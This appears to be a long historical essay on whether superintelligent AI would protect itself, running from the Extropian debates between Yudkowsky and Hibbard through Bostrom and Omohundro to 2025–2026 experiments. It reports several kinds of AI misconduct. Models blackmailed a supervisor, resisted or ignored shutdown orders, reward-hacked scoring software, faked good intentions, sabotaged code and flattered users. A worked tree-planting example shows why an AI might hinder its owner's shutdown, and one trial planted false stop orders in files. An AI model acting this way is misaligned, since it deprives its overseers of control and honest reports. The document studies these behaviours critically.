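
Hanson and his colleagues also considered "quiet" civilisations, which don't expand and are hard to see. They calculated that fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations must turn "loud", or start expanding, for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have been active in our galaxy. They thought this fraction was depressingly low for anyone hoping to find neighbours. Bradbury expected all civilisations to stay at home, so his view would have required a fraction at least that low.

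## Can motives be designed in? Yudkowsky and Hibbard, 1996 to 2006

Bradbury and Leitl argued about motives that would arise whatever a superintelligence's builders intended. Yudkowsky thought by then that the builders could choose what it wanted, and that everything depended on their choosing well. He had started out in November 1996, when he was seventeen, expecting superintelligences to be good without any help from us.

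Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, sent the Extropians his correspondence with Tim Freeman, who had read his web pages. Freeman disagreed with the goal of reaching the Singularity as soon as possible. He wanted to maximise the chance of reaching it at all, because he thought the suffering during a delay was small compared with what people would lose if it never came. He also thought that nobody knew how to build a stable transhuman society, and that human social practices might be the wrong ones to build into new minds.

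Yudkowsky replied that the quickest route was also the most likely to succeed, because he doubted that civilisation had much time left. "The Powers will be ethical," he wrote, adding that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow. He argued that superintelligences would take our atoms without even keeping backup copies of us only if our survival threatened them and human life had no meaning.

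Neither condition is necessary, because a superintelligence might be indifferent to us. Yudkowsky assumed that if human life matters, any sufficiently intelligent mind will notice this and act on it.

By September 2000, Yudkowsky no longer relied on that assumption, and he told the Extropians that an AI might use people for spare parts. A subscriber objected that nobody hands a three-year-old the controls of nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky answered that "we don't have a choice", and that programmers would have to get it right the first time by designing an AI that was a friend and so would recover from their other mistakes. That month he interrupted work on a paper about AI to write a small supplement on the subject. The following April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* a draft more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

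### Borrowed desirability

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, puts numbers on the distinction between supergoals and subgoals. A subgoal borrows its desirability from whatever it leads to:

desirability of subgoal = chance that it leads to the goal × desirability of the goal.

In his example, taking action A is worth 23.75 and not taking it is worth 8.94, so A has an advantage of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI learns that A is worth only 19, A's advantage falls to 10.06 and E's value to 8.35. If A lost its advantage, E would be worth nothing, however long the AI had pursued it.

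Human goals are much less orderly, and Yudkowsky called the human system a "godawful mess". Critics suggested that an AI might also pursue a subgoal for so long that it became a habit and outlasted its original purpose. Yudkowsky noticed that they nearly always chose subgoals such as survival, which humans already want for other reasons, so he tested the idea on a mistake that no human would make. Every evening for eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI the time between 6:22 and 6:53. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has formed the habit of starting with a six, answers "six-thirteen". The AI would regard this as an error and try to prevent it, because the habit serves none of its goals. He thought it would treat a habit of self-preservation the same way.

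Others asked whether an AI that was curious for the sake of Friendliness might come to find curiosity more interesting and drop Friendliness. Yudkowsky said the question made perfect sense about a human but was gibberish about an AI. He argued that an AI would choose whatever best served its supergoals and would have no separate measure of how interesting a goal was.

He was right about the AI he had specified, but nobody had built one. If programmers instead reward a learning system for useful behaviour, the reward may lead it to value the means as well as the end, as seems to happen with people who come to love money.

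### Survival and the wrong supergoal

Yudkowsky accepted that some subgoals would appear without anyone designing them, because they help with so many supergoals. This idea later became known as instrumental convergence. He thought that a typical goal-seeking mind wants the future to contain a capable mind with the same goals, and that surviving is an easy way to arrange this. A mind whose goal can be permanently completed has no reason to continue afterwards.

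Another convergent subgoal on Yudkowsky's list was turning all nearby matter, including human bodies, into computers. The gain might be tiny, but an AI would still pursue it if its goals took no account of how the matter was arranged. He nevertheless denied that convergence was a "killer problem", because a subgoal cannot override the supergoal it serves, so an AI with the right supergoal would leave us alone.

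Programmers could easily choose a wrong supergoal by giving an AI a conclusion without the reasons for it. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI whose supergoal was driving on the right would keep to the right even if that killed more people, whereas one whose supergoal was reducing accidents could use accident figures to choose a side. Similarly, an AI with the sole supergoal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might turn the Solar System into a computer to work on it. The mathematicians also wanted to be alive to read the answer, but the AI's supergoal didn't include that.

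He thought that this blunder would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". If an AI did have Friendliness as its supergoal, he expected that by the time it was intelligent enough to destroy the Solar System, it would notice that doing so was unfriendly. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.

The supergoal would also have to be open to correction. In July 2001, Yudkowsky objected when Anders Sandberg wrote of "pre-programmed" friendliness, because he wanted the AI to learn people's moral views and also how people correct them. Goertzel warned in 2002 that nobody could work out from first principles whether such a system would remain stable. He compared it to the weather and expected the real study to begin with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that a mind trying to improve itself makes choices and doesn't drift at random.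 That answer describes how a successful design would behave but gives little reason to expect one, and Goertzel's advice to wait for experiments was better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new aim for a Friendly AI. The AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we wish we were, and then act where those wishes agree. In May 2003, Yudkowsky had still described a Friendly AI as a real mind that would grow morally as humans do. By 2004 he preferred to call it an optimisation process, and the moral growth would take place in its forecast of humanity.

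Yudkowsky explained the idea with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred has decided on A, his volition in Yudkowsky's sense is to have B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If the AI predicts that an older Fred would be horrified by the murder, it doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

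Because such forecasts can go wrong, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how unpredictable each one is, how much it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person today. The AI should need much better evidence to act on our behalf than to prevent something. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the process should shut down safely.

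Fred's ideal of himself is kind, but another man might wish he felt less pity, and the same procedure would then predict a crueller version of him. Yudkowsky hoped that other people's wishes would outweigh such cases. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that the wishes would converge, because any prediction gives a range of possible futures. He also pointed out that a safe shutdown would not stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method.

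Yudkowsky considered the discussion premature. He compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution, because nobody yet knew how to make an AI hold any chosen aim. An AI rewarded through a button might fill the Solar System with ever larger records of its total reward, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

### Hibbard's loving machines

The smiley faces were a jab at Bill Hibbard, who thought a machine could learn what to value from people's faces and voices. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from injuring a human. He argued that laws are ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

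Hibbard preferred reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and repeats whatever earns it a reward. Animals learn similarly from food and pain. Under his plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's expressions, voices and body language. They would then use this learned recognition as the source of reward for a much more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, so it could take the future into account. In May 2003 Hibbard added that the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people, screened as carefully as those who control major weapons.

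Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children. A machine that wanted to be with us might force its company on people who preferred to be alone, so he thought it should instead want us to want its company. He also argued that it should not value its own interests, because we would understand its thoughts too poorly to tell when it was putting itself first.

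Hibbard therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that an intelligent machine doesn't have to be selfish. He doesn't discuss in his article whether an unselfish machine might still protect itself in order to make us happy.

### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that a drug could satisfy such a machine's values, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace us with the mannequins.

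Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind connects its simple values to a rich model of the world. A baby starts by loving warmth, milk and smiles, and ends up loving its mother. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

In this example, Hibbard presumably loved his wife as well as the sound. He knew from his model of the world that a tape recording was not his wife, but this mattered to him because of his other values. If he had valued only the sound, he could have understood the difference and still bought the tape recorder.

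The dispute revived in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared Hibbard's plan to a well-known story in which the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. In a note to the published version, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2012) admits that the story may be apocryphal but says that failures of this type are a real concern in practice.

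In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario needed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard had also complained that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiling human from a smiley face, but doubted that it would separate them when deciding what to value. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats. After the AI matures, it encounters 18 new objects, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all 15 training examples, but they disagree about the smiley faces. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the new objects into good and bad,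 and the training examples logically rule out none of them. Which one the AI uses depends on how it generalises, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will sort them as we would.

Hibbard replied that people agree very well about what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had revised his plan along these lines in 2004. One set of processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of those it already recognised as human. Another set would learn how to behave, reinforced by the happiness the first set detected.

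Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine could now meet its goal with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". The revised plan is circular in a way the original was not, because the humans the machine recognises decide what it will recognise as human. If it began to count dolls as people, the dolls would help decide what counts as human. Hibbard could fairly answer that real people would correct such a crude mistake while only they gave feedback. They might not be able to once the machine could make dolls that always agreed with it.

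Hibbard also challenged Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the plan, with six conditions. One was that the machine should count the dead as having the lowest possible happiness. Suppose nine people score 8 out of 10 for happiness and one scores 2, for an average of 7.4. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8. If that person is counted as 0 instead, the average falls to 7.2, and the machine no longer has a reason to kill. Yudkowsky called the list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". The condition does fix this flaw, but a correct formula for combining people's happiness is little use if the machine misidentifies people or happiness.

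Yudkowsky admitted that he had made a related mistake for years. He said that people search for plans that achieve what they want, so they consider other plans stupid and expect an intelligent machine to avoid them. He insisted that a machine can't inspect its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." He granted that *Creating Friendly AI* was a legitimate example of what not to do. A few days later, he couldn't think of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics.

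### Models trained on human approval

Companies have since tried something close to Hibbard's plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions become the reward used to train the first. The 2001 article proposed the same two stages, but with happy faces instead of approval of answers. A company that collects new comparisons as its model changes also comes closer to the 2004 revision.

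Hibbard was right that machines could learn human categories from examples. Today's models can tell a smiley face from a smiling person and explain why nobody would want to be replaced by a doll, although no programmer defined these things for them. He was also right to put trained values before laws. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives reasons for most of its guidance and contains only a few absolute rules. Giving reasons also follows Yudkowsky's 2001 advice to pass them on along with the conclusions.

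But Yudkowsky was right that a system can learn the proxy better than the aim behind it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had wanted a more helpful model, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to flattery.

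OpenAI's model may not have understood that its flattery was unhelpful, but ignorance is a poor explanation in other cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that models cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring software. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, the model searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which had already been calculated there, and returned it. When asked, models that cheated in such ways could say that this was not what the user wanted. Hibbard had considered it contradictory for a machine to be so capable and still pursue the wrong thing, but these models did so on a small scale.

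Good behaviour learned from feedback in one setting can also fail to carry over to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and also began to fake good intentions and sabotage code in tests unrelated to those tasks. Ordinary training on human feedback then made it behave well in conversations like the training examples, but it still misbehaved when working on longer tasks by itself. This is close to what one would expect from Yudkowsky's 15 examples.

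One of the remedies fits neither man's theory very well. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear. The model apparently learned something different from the same rewards depending on how it understood the task.

None of this supports Yudkowsky's 2003 claim that Hibbard's design was "invariably fatal". The failures have so far been limited, and researchers have been able to study and partly correct them, as he had predicted in 2001. But these models could not replace the people rating them, so their record is weak evidence about a machine that could produce its own approval.

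### Who chooses the values

Hibbard thought the larger danger was who would own the machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations. Companies would make them value profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement and government regulation could make these organisations protect everyone's interests.

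Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who believed AIs simply do as they are told would misunderstand the problem and cause a disaster by accident, while anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered this would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit.

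This last step repeats his mistake of 1996, with human programmers in place of the Powers. An owner who can give an AI fair values may not want to, and the person who knows how may not be the owner. His argument about accidents is stronger, since OpenAI's model flattered people even though the company never wanted it to.

When Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule, Hibbard drafted one. It would require any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a single high-end AI chip today, to have human happiness as its only initial value. He suggested either a single government project or licensed private ones with inspectors on their design teams. Powerful chips might be designed to stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate, and treaties would extend the system to other countries.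 Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation and that experts would need to revise the proposal.

The inspections were more promising than the rule they were meant to enforce, because the rule would have required the design that Yudkowsky considered fatal. A government can order companies to train their machines on human happiness, but if nobody knows how to do that reliably, the order mainly ensures that they all make the same mistake. Yudkowsky thought Congress could not understand how little it knew. That was a reason to regulate testing and access to computers before regulating values. He had no good alternative for dealing with developers who ignored his advice. In May 2006, Hibbard asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react (*a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, 2006). If not, he wanted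 to know how anyone would enforce a friendly design without a government.

Goertzel thought the key difference was over speed. If a single project could suddenly leap ahead, its designers' understanding would matter most, and the law might be too slow. If AI improved gradually, governments would have time to act and the owners' interests would matter more. AI has so far developed over years at several large companies, which is closer to Hibbard's picture. In the later *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard said he worried less about an AI that exterminated humanity because it couldn't learn our values than about one that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful masters.

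## Self-preservation as a means to any goal, and tests on AI models

As the lists grew quieter, Nick Bostrom brought several of their arguments into academic philosophy. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) cites Hanson's 1998 debate and *Creating Friendly AI*, and describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The superintelligence turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

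Yudkowsky had said much the same about shoes and the Riemann hypothesis. Bostrom paired his example with its opposite, a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to free itself. He thought either was possible, because an artificial mind need not share any human motive.

Like Yudkowsky, he expected such a mind to keep its goal. He wrote that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. He limited this argument to minds with a clearly defined top goal, and doubted that humans have one. He recommended building superintelligence with such a goal. He thought that doing so with great care, as soon as possible, would minimise the overall risk, because the superintelligence could then protect us from nanotechnological weapons.

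### Bad outcomes without a bad goal

The paperclip disaster starts with a programmer's mistake. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered how competition could ruin the future even without such a mistake. The essay came from the same circle. In an October 2004 reply on SL4, Michael Wilson quoted Bostrom as saying that it had been half-written since 2001.

In one of his scenarios, uploads pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their personal lives. An upload who insists on doing these things herself may enjoy it, but she is less efficient and loses ground to the others. The process could end in a rich and very productive society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who give up music, jokes and friendship for constant drudgery do best.

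Bostrom doubted that play and display would survive as ways of showing others how fit or trustworthy somebody is. Professional lenders, for example, already look at a customer's bank statements rather than his Rolex.

Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that careful copying could make random mutations negligible. But he thought new traits would also come from learning, enhancement and the unforeseen effects of combining modules, which is close to Leitl's worry about back doors. He also thought some of the first uploads would already want to multiply. He therefore proposed that a singleton change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives.

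Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares a future decided by competition to the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or weapons that favour defenders so much that a community can ignore its rivals. If each had an independent 50% chance of being absent, the chance that all three were absent would be 12.5%. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are absent, the chance of such a future would then be at least 12.5%.

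Steve Omohundro argued that even a single AI, with no competitors, would have reasons to protect itself.

### Drives and reasons

Omohundro presented his argument to AI researchers at the University of Memphis on 3 March 2008. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm, because a sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to do certain things, such as improving itself. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

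In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower holds back. Most people fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of their other aims. He divided the argument into two theses.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal (his term for a supergoal). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Skill at planning routes, for example, can help an ambulance crew reach a hospital or a gang escape after robbing a bank. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

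One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and want to do it, as Yudkowsky believed in 1996. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a mind could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

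Bostrom says that the thesis is only about what is possible. This makes it hard to refute, but it also limits what we can conclude from it. A paperclip maximiser may be possible and still be an unlikely product of the way people build AI.

His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Besides self-preservation, he lists keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

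Bostrom considers keeping one's goals even more basic than survival. Software that can copy itself may not care which copy continues, as long as something with the same goal does. But it may have reasons to change its goals. For example, if others can inspect them, it might decide to value keeping promises for their own sake so that others will trust it in a deal.

He also argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to send probes elsewhere. It could use distant matter to build defences, or to build computers that work out how best to use the planet. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep collecting resources to recheck its count, if it could do so without sacrificing anything it valued. This weakens Bradbury's case for staying at home, because Bradbury had mainly considered whether distant computers would help a mind to think.

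The theses still allowed predictions about a superintelligence's motives. Bostrom names three sources of evidence for them: what competent designers intended, what an upload inherited from a human, and what would be useful for almost any goal. The second closely resembles Hanson's legacy. The third can apply even to an AI without ancestors or rivals, where Hanson's method helped least.

### The value of staying switched on

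Suppose an AI wants only to get as many trees planted as possible. It has planted 100 today, and if it keeps running it expects to reach 1,000. There is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, in which case the total will stay at 100. If the AI does nothing about this, the expected total is

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 820.

It could spend some of its time hindering the owner. That would reduce the chance of a shutdown to 5%, but the lost time would cost it 50 trees. The expected total would then be

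0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100 − 50 = 905.

So the AI hinders the owner, though it places no value on its own existence. In general, interfering is worthwhile if

(g − f) × (U − P) > c,

where g is the chance of a shutdown if the AI does nothing, f is the smaller chance if it interferes, U and P are the results it expects if it does and doesn't keep running, and c is the cost of interfering. Here the left side is 0.15 × 900, or 135 trees, and the cost is 50. The table changes only the results the AI expects.

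| Situation | Trees if it keeps running | Trees if the owner stops it | Gain from interfering, before the cost of 50 | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would continue its work | 1,000 | 100 | 135 | To interfere |
| Another AI would take over | 1,000 | 800 | 30 | To leave the owner alone |
| A better AI would take over | 1,000 | 1,200 | −30 | To be stopped |
| It wanted only today's 100 trees | 100 | 100 | 0 | To leave the owner alone |

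The argument therefore applies only if the AI has a goal that it can still advance and that would be less likely to be achieved without it. The AI must also know about the threat and have some way to reduce it. An AI that doesn't know about the switch has no reason to interfere with it.

Its goals must also give it no strong reason to accept being stopped. If the AI counted disobeying its owner as a loss of 200 trees, it would lose 250 by interfering, more than the 135 it would gain. That protection could fail if the AI had more to gain. With a million trees to plant instead of 1,000, the gain would be about 150,000, far more than the 250 it would lose.

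The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected results of continuing to those of being shut down will reliably prevent the shutdown. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares about tampering with the shutdown button only because of the results. Thorstad questions whether we have to build agents like that. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to continue only as long as nobody has asked it to stop.

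Thorstad finds two more gaps in the usual argument. First, an agent may have many goals, and survival can help with one of them without helping with all of them taken together. Second, the argument that AI could cause human extinction requires agents to resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe, which would frustrate a great many goals, such as curing people's diseases. The paperclip maximiser remains a danger because it has only one goal, but showing that real systems will resemble it requires a further argument.

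The philosopher Dmitri Gallow draws a related distinction between the claim that power would be useful for most goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts this distinction. The AI in the tree example pursues what is useful only because the example assumes that it does.

### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

By 2025, researchers could give language models tools and see what they did. In a test by Anthropic, as Thorstad describes it, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

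Anthropic also tried the scenario on models from other companies. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), most of them resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or similar behaviour when the researchers removed the less harmful options. This is good evidence that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but poor evidence of how often it would do so at work, where it could usually object, ask someone else or simply fail at the task. The emails also resemble the set-up of a thriller, in which a character who learns such a secret generally uses it, so the models may have been following a pattern from the many thrillers in their training data.

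At Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the model was shown a notice that asking for the next problem would start a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

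When the researchers added an instruction to comply with the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Sources disagree about how Grok 4 behaved under stronger instructions. Thorstad reports 2% when the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, whereas *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports about 90% under what seems to be a similar condition. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports rates of up to 97% for models explicitly told not to interfere. The figures probably come from different versions of the experiment, so little can be concluded about Grok 4 without the exact wording and placement of the instructions.

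Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might have misunderstood their instructions. The original researchers had told the models to finish the problems, then warned them of an interruption without making clear how to respond. Thorstad reports that when the DeepMind team told three leading models to let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely.

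It also disappeared when the team explained the shutdown by saying that the model would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model that feared for its existence should have found this alarming. The result fits the third row of the table, where an AI that cares only about its trees welcomes a better successor. It fits the simpler explanation equally well, since a reason makes it clearer that the person giving the order means it.

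Misunderstood instructions explain the results better than a wish to live does, but the behavior could still do harm. People give unclear orders every day, and a worker who disables an alarm because he was told to finish the job is dangerous whatever his motives. Thorstad also cautions that Palisade used only one task, in which nobody could be harmed much, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

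### Stopping agents in the middle of a job

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *ShutdownMod*. They took 150 records of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, cut each one off at ten different points, and inserted an order to stop. They tested seven models with six wordings of the order, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether an order came from the person in charge.

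Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a more varied set called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on records of real developers' conversations. Most of the rates were much higher without the signature check. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate trial, in which the researchers hid a false order in a file or query result the agent had to read. In that trial, the right response was to carry on.

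| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Obeyed a false order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders, but it obeyed every order it could check and almost none of the false ones. That looks more like caution about orders it couldn't check than a wish to survive. Gemini obeyed nearly every order, including most of the false ones, so anyone who could add a sentence to its files could have stopped its work.

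Caution doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' conversations came after the model had checked the order and found it genuine. Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave and found that in 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, the model said the task should come first. Some models said they had nearly finished. Kimi was warned that its budget was running out and ordered to stop, but took this as a reason to hurry up and apply its fix. On the first set of programming tasks, models gave no reason for about half the failures. The researchers warn that the reasons a model states may not be what caused its behavior.

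Compliance also varied with the wording of the order. In all three settings, models complied most often when they learned that the people who wanted the task had cancelled it, so finishing would achieve nothing. We would expect this of agents that cared only about the task. But the cancellation notice also didn't threaten to end the program, so an agent that cared about its survival had less reason to resist it. A concern for survival can hardly explain why the plain request to stop working, which didn't threaten the program either, produced the most failures in the developers' conversations (2.7%).

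Migliarini and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a bias towards survival more directly. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, they had models decide whether a new system should replace an old one. As *Existential Indifference* describes the test, the model sometimes plays the old system and sometimes the new one. If it invents costs of switching when it plays the old system, but dismisses the same costs when it plays the new one, the researchers infer that it favours itself. This is a clever way to look for Yudkowsky's observer-biased goals, because only the model's position changes.

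But such a bias could come from imitating how people talk about their own jobs. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which makes a small model choose between staying on and stopping, warns that choosing to stay on does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. It also cites experiments by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to preserve a different model. Self-preservation in any simple sense can't explain that behaviour.

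### "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything"

On 21 November 2025 Keith Henson forwarded Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* to the ExI chat list and to extropolis, an online group with roots in the old Extropian circle. Drexler is the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* introduced many Extropians to nanotechnology. Drexler (2025) argued that people expect AI to have a will of its own because every intelligence they have met came from evolution. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*.

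Drexler argues that evolution and AI training select for different things. Animals' abilities all evolved to serve survival and reproduction. When engineers train a language model, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text or answers questions better. They also choose among designs and training methods by how well the resulting systems work. Nothing in this process rewards a system for continuing to exist. He thinks training is closer to breeding cattle for milk than to evolution in the wild, and Boudry and Friederich made a similar argument against Hendrycks.

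Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence follows from its premises, but points out that Bostrom's thesis is about systems that act on final goals, and a system can reason about goals without having any. For example, an AI might work out the best way to plant trees, hand over the plan and stop. He proposes organising large projects so that some systems suggest plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited tasks.

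He does expect some human-like behaviour, because the text that models learn from is full of people who want to live and to gain power. He thinks these learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's instincts. An experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the idea that models can learn self-preservation from text. Researchers trained models on short example answers that treated shutdown as a loss of accumulated context and unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The trained behaviour carried over to these new situations. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own continuation, but it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

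So models can learn to talk of self-preservation from examples, without any struggle for survival. It is less certain that such talk is easy to remove. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites an earlier study in which Perez and colleagues questioned models about their preferences. They found that more training on human feedback, which was meant to make models helpful and harmless, increased the stated wish to avoid a shutdown.

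The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees with Drexler. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that we use the word "goal" for both the permanent drives of animals and the narrow targets of programs. He writes that a language model that nobody prompts will just sit there until the end of time. That is true of a chatbot, but companies now also give models long jobs to do on their own, and a model doing such a job has already been prompted.

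*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong post, argues against Drexler. To complete a long task in an unpredictable world, a system has to keep finding ways around new obstacles. A system that does this behaves as though it wants the result, whatever goes on inside it. A reader objected that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this shows only that one can do a thing without wanting that particular thing, not that one can do it without wanting anything at all.

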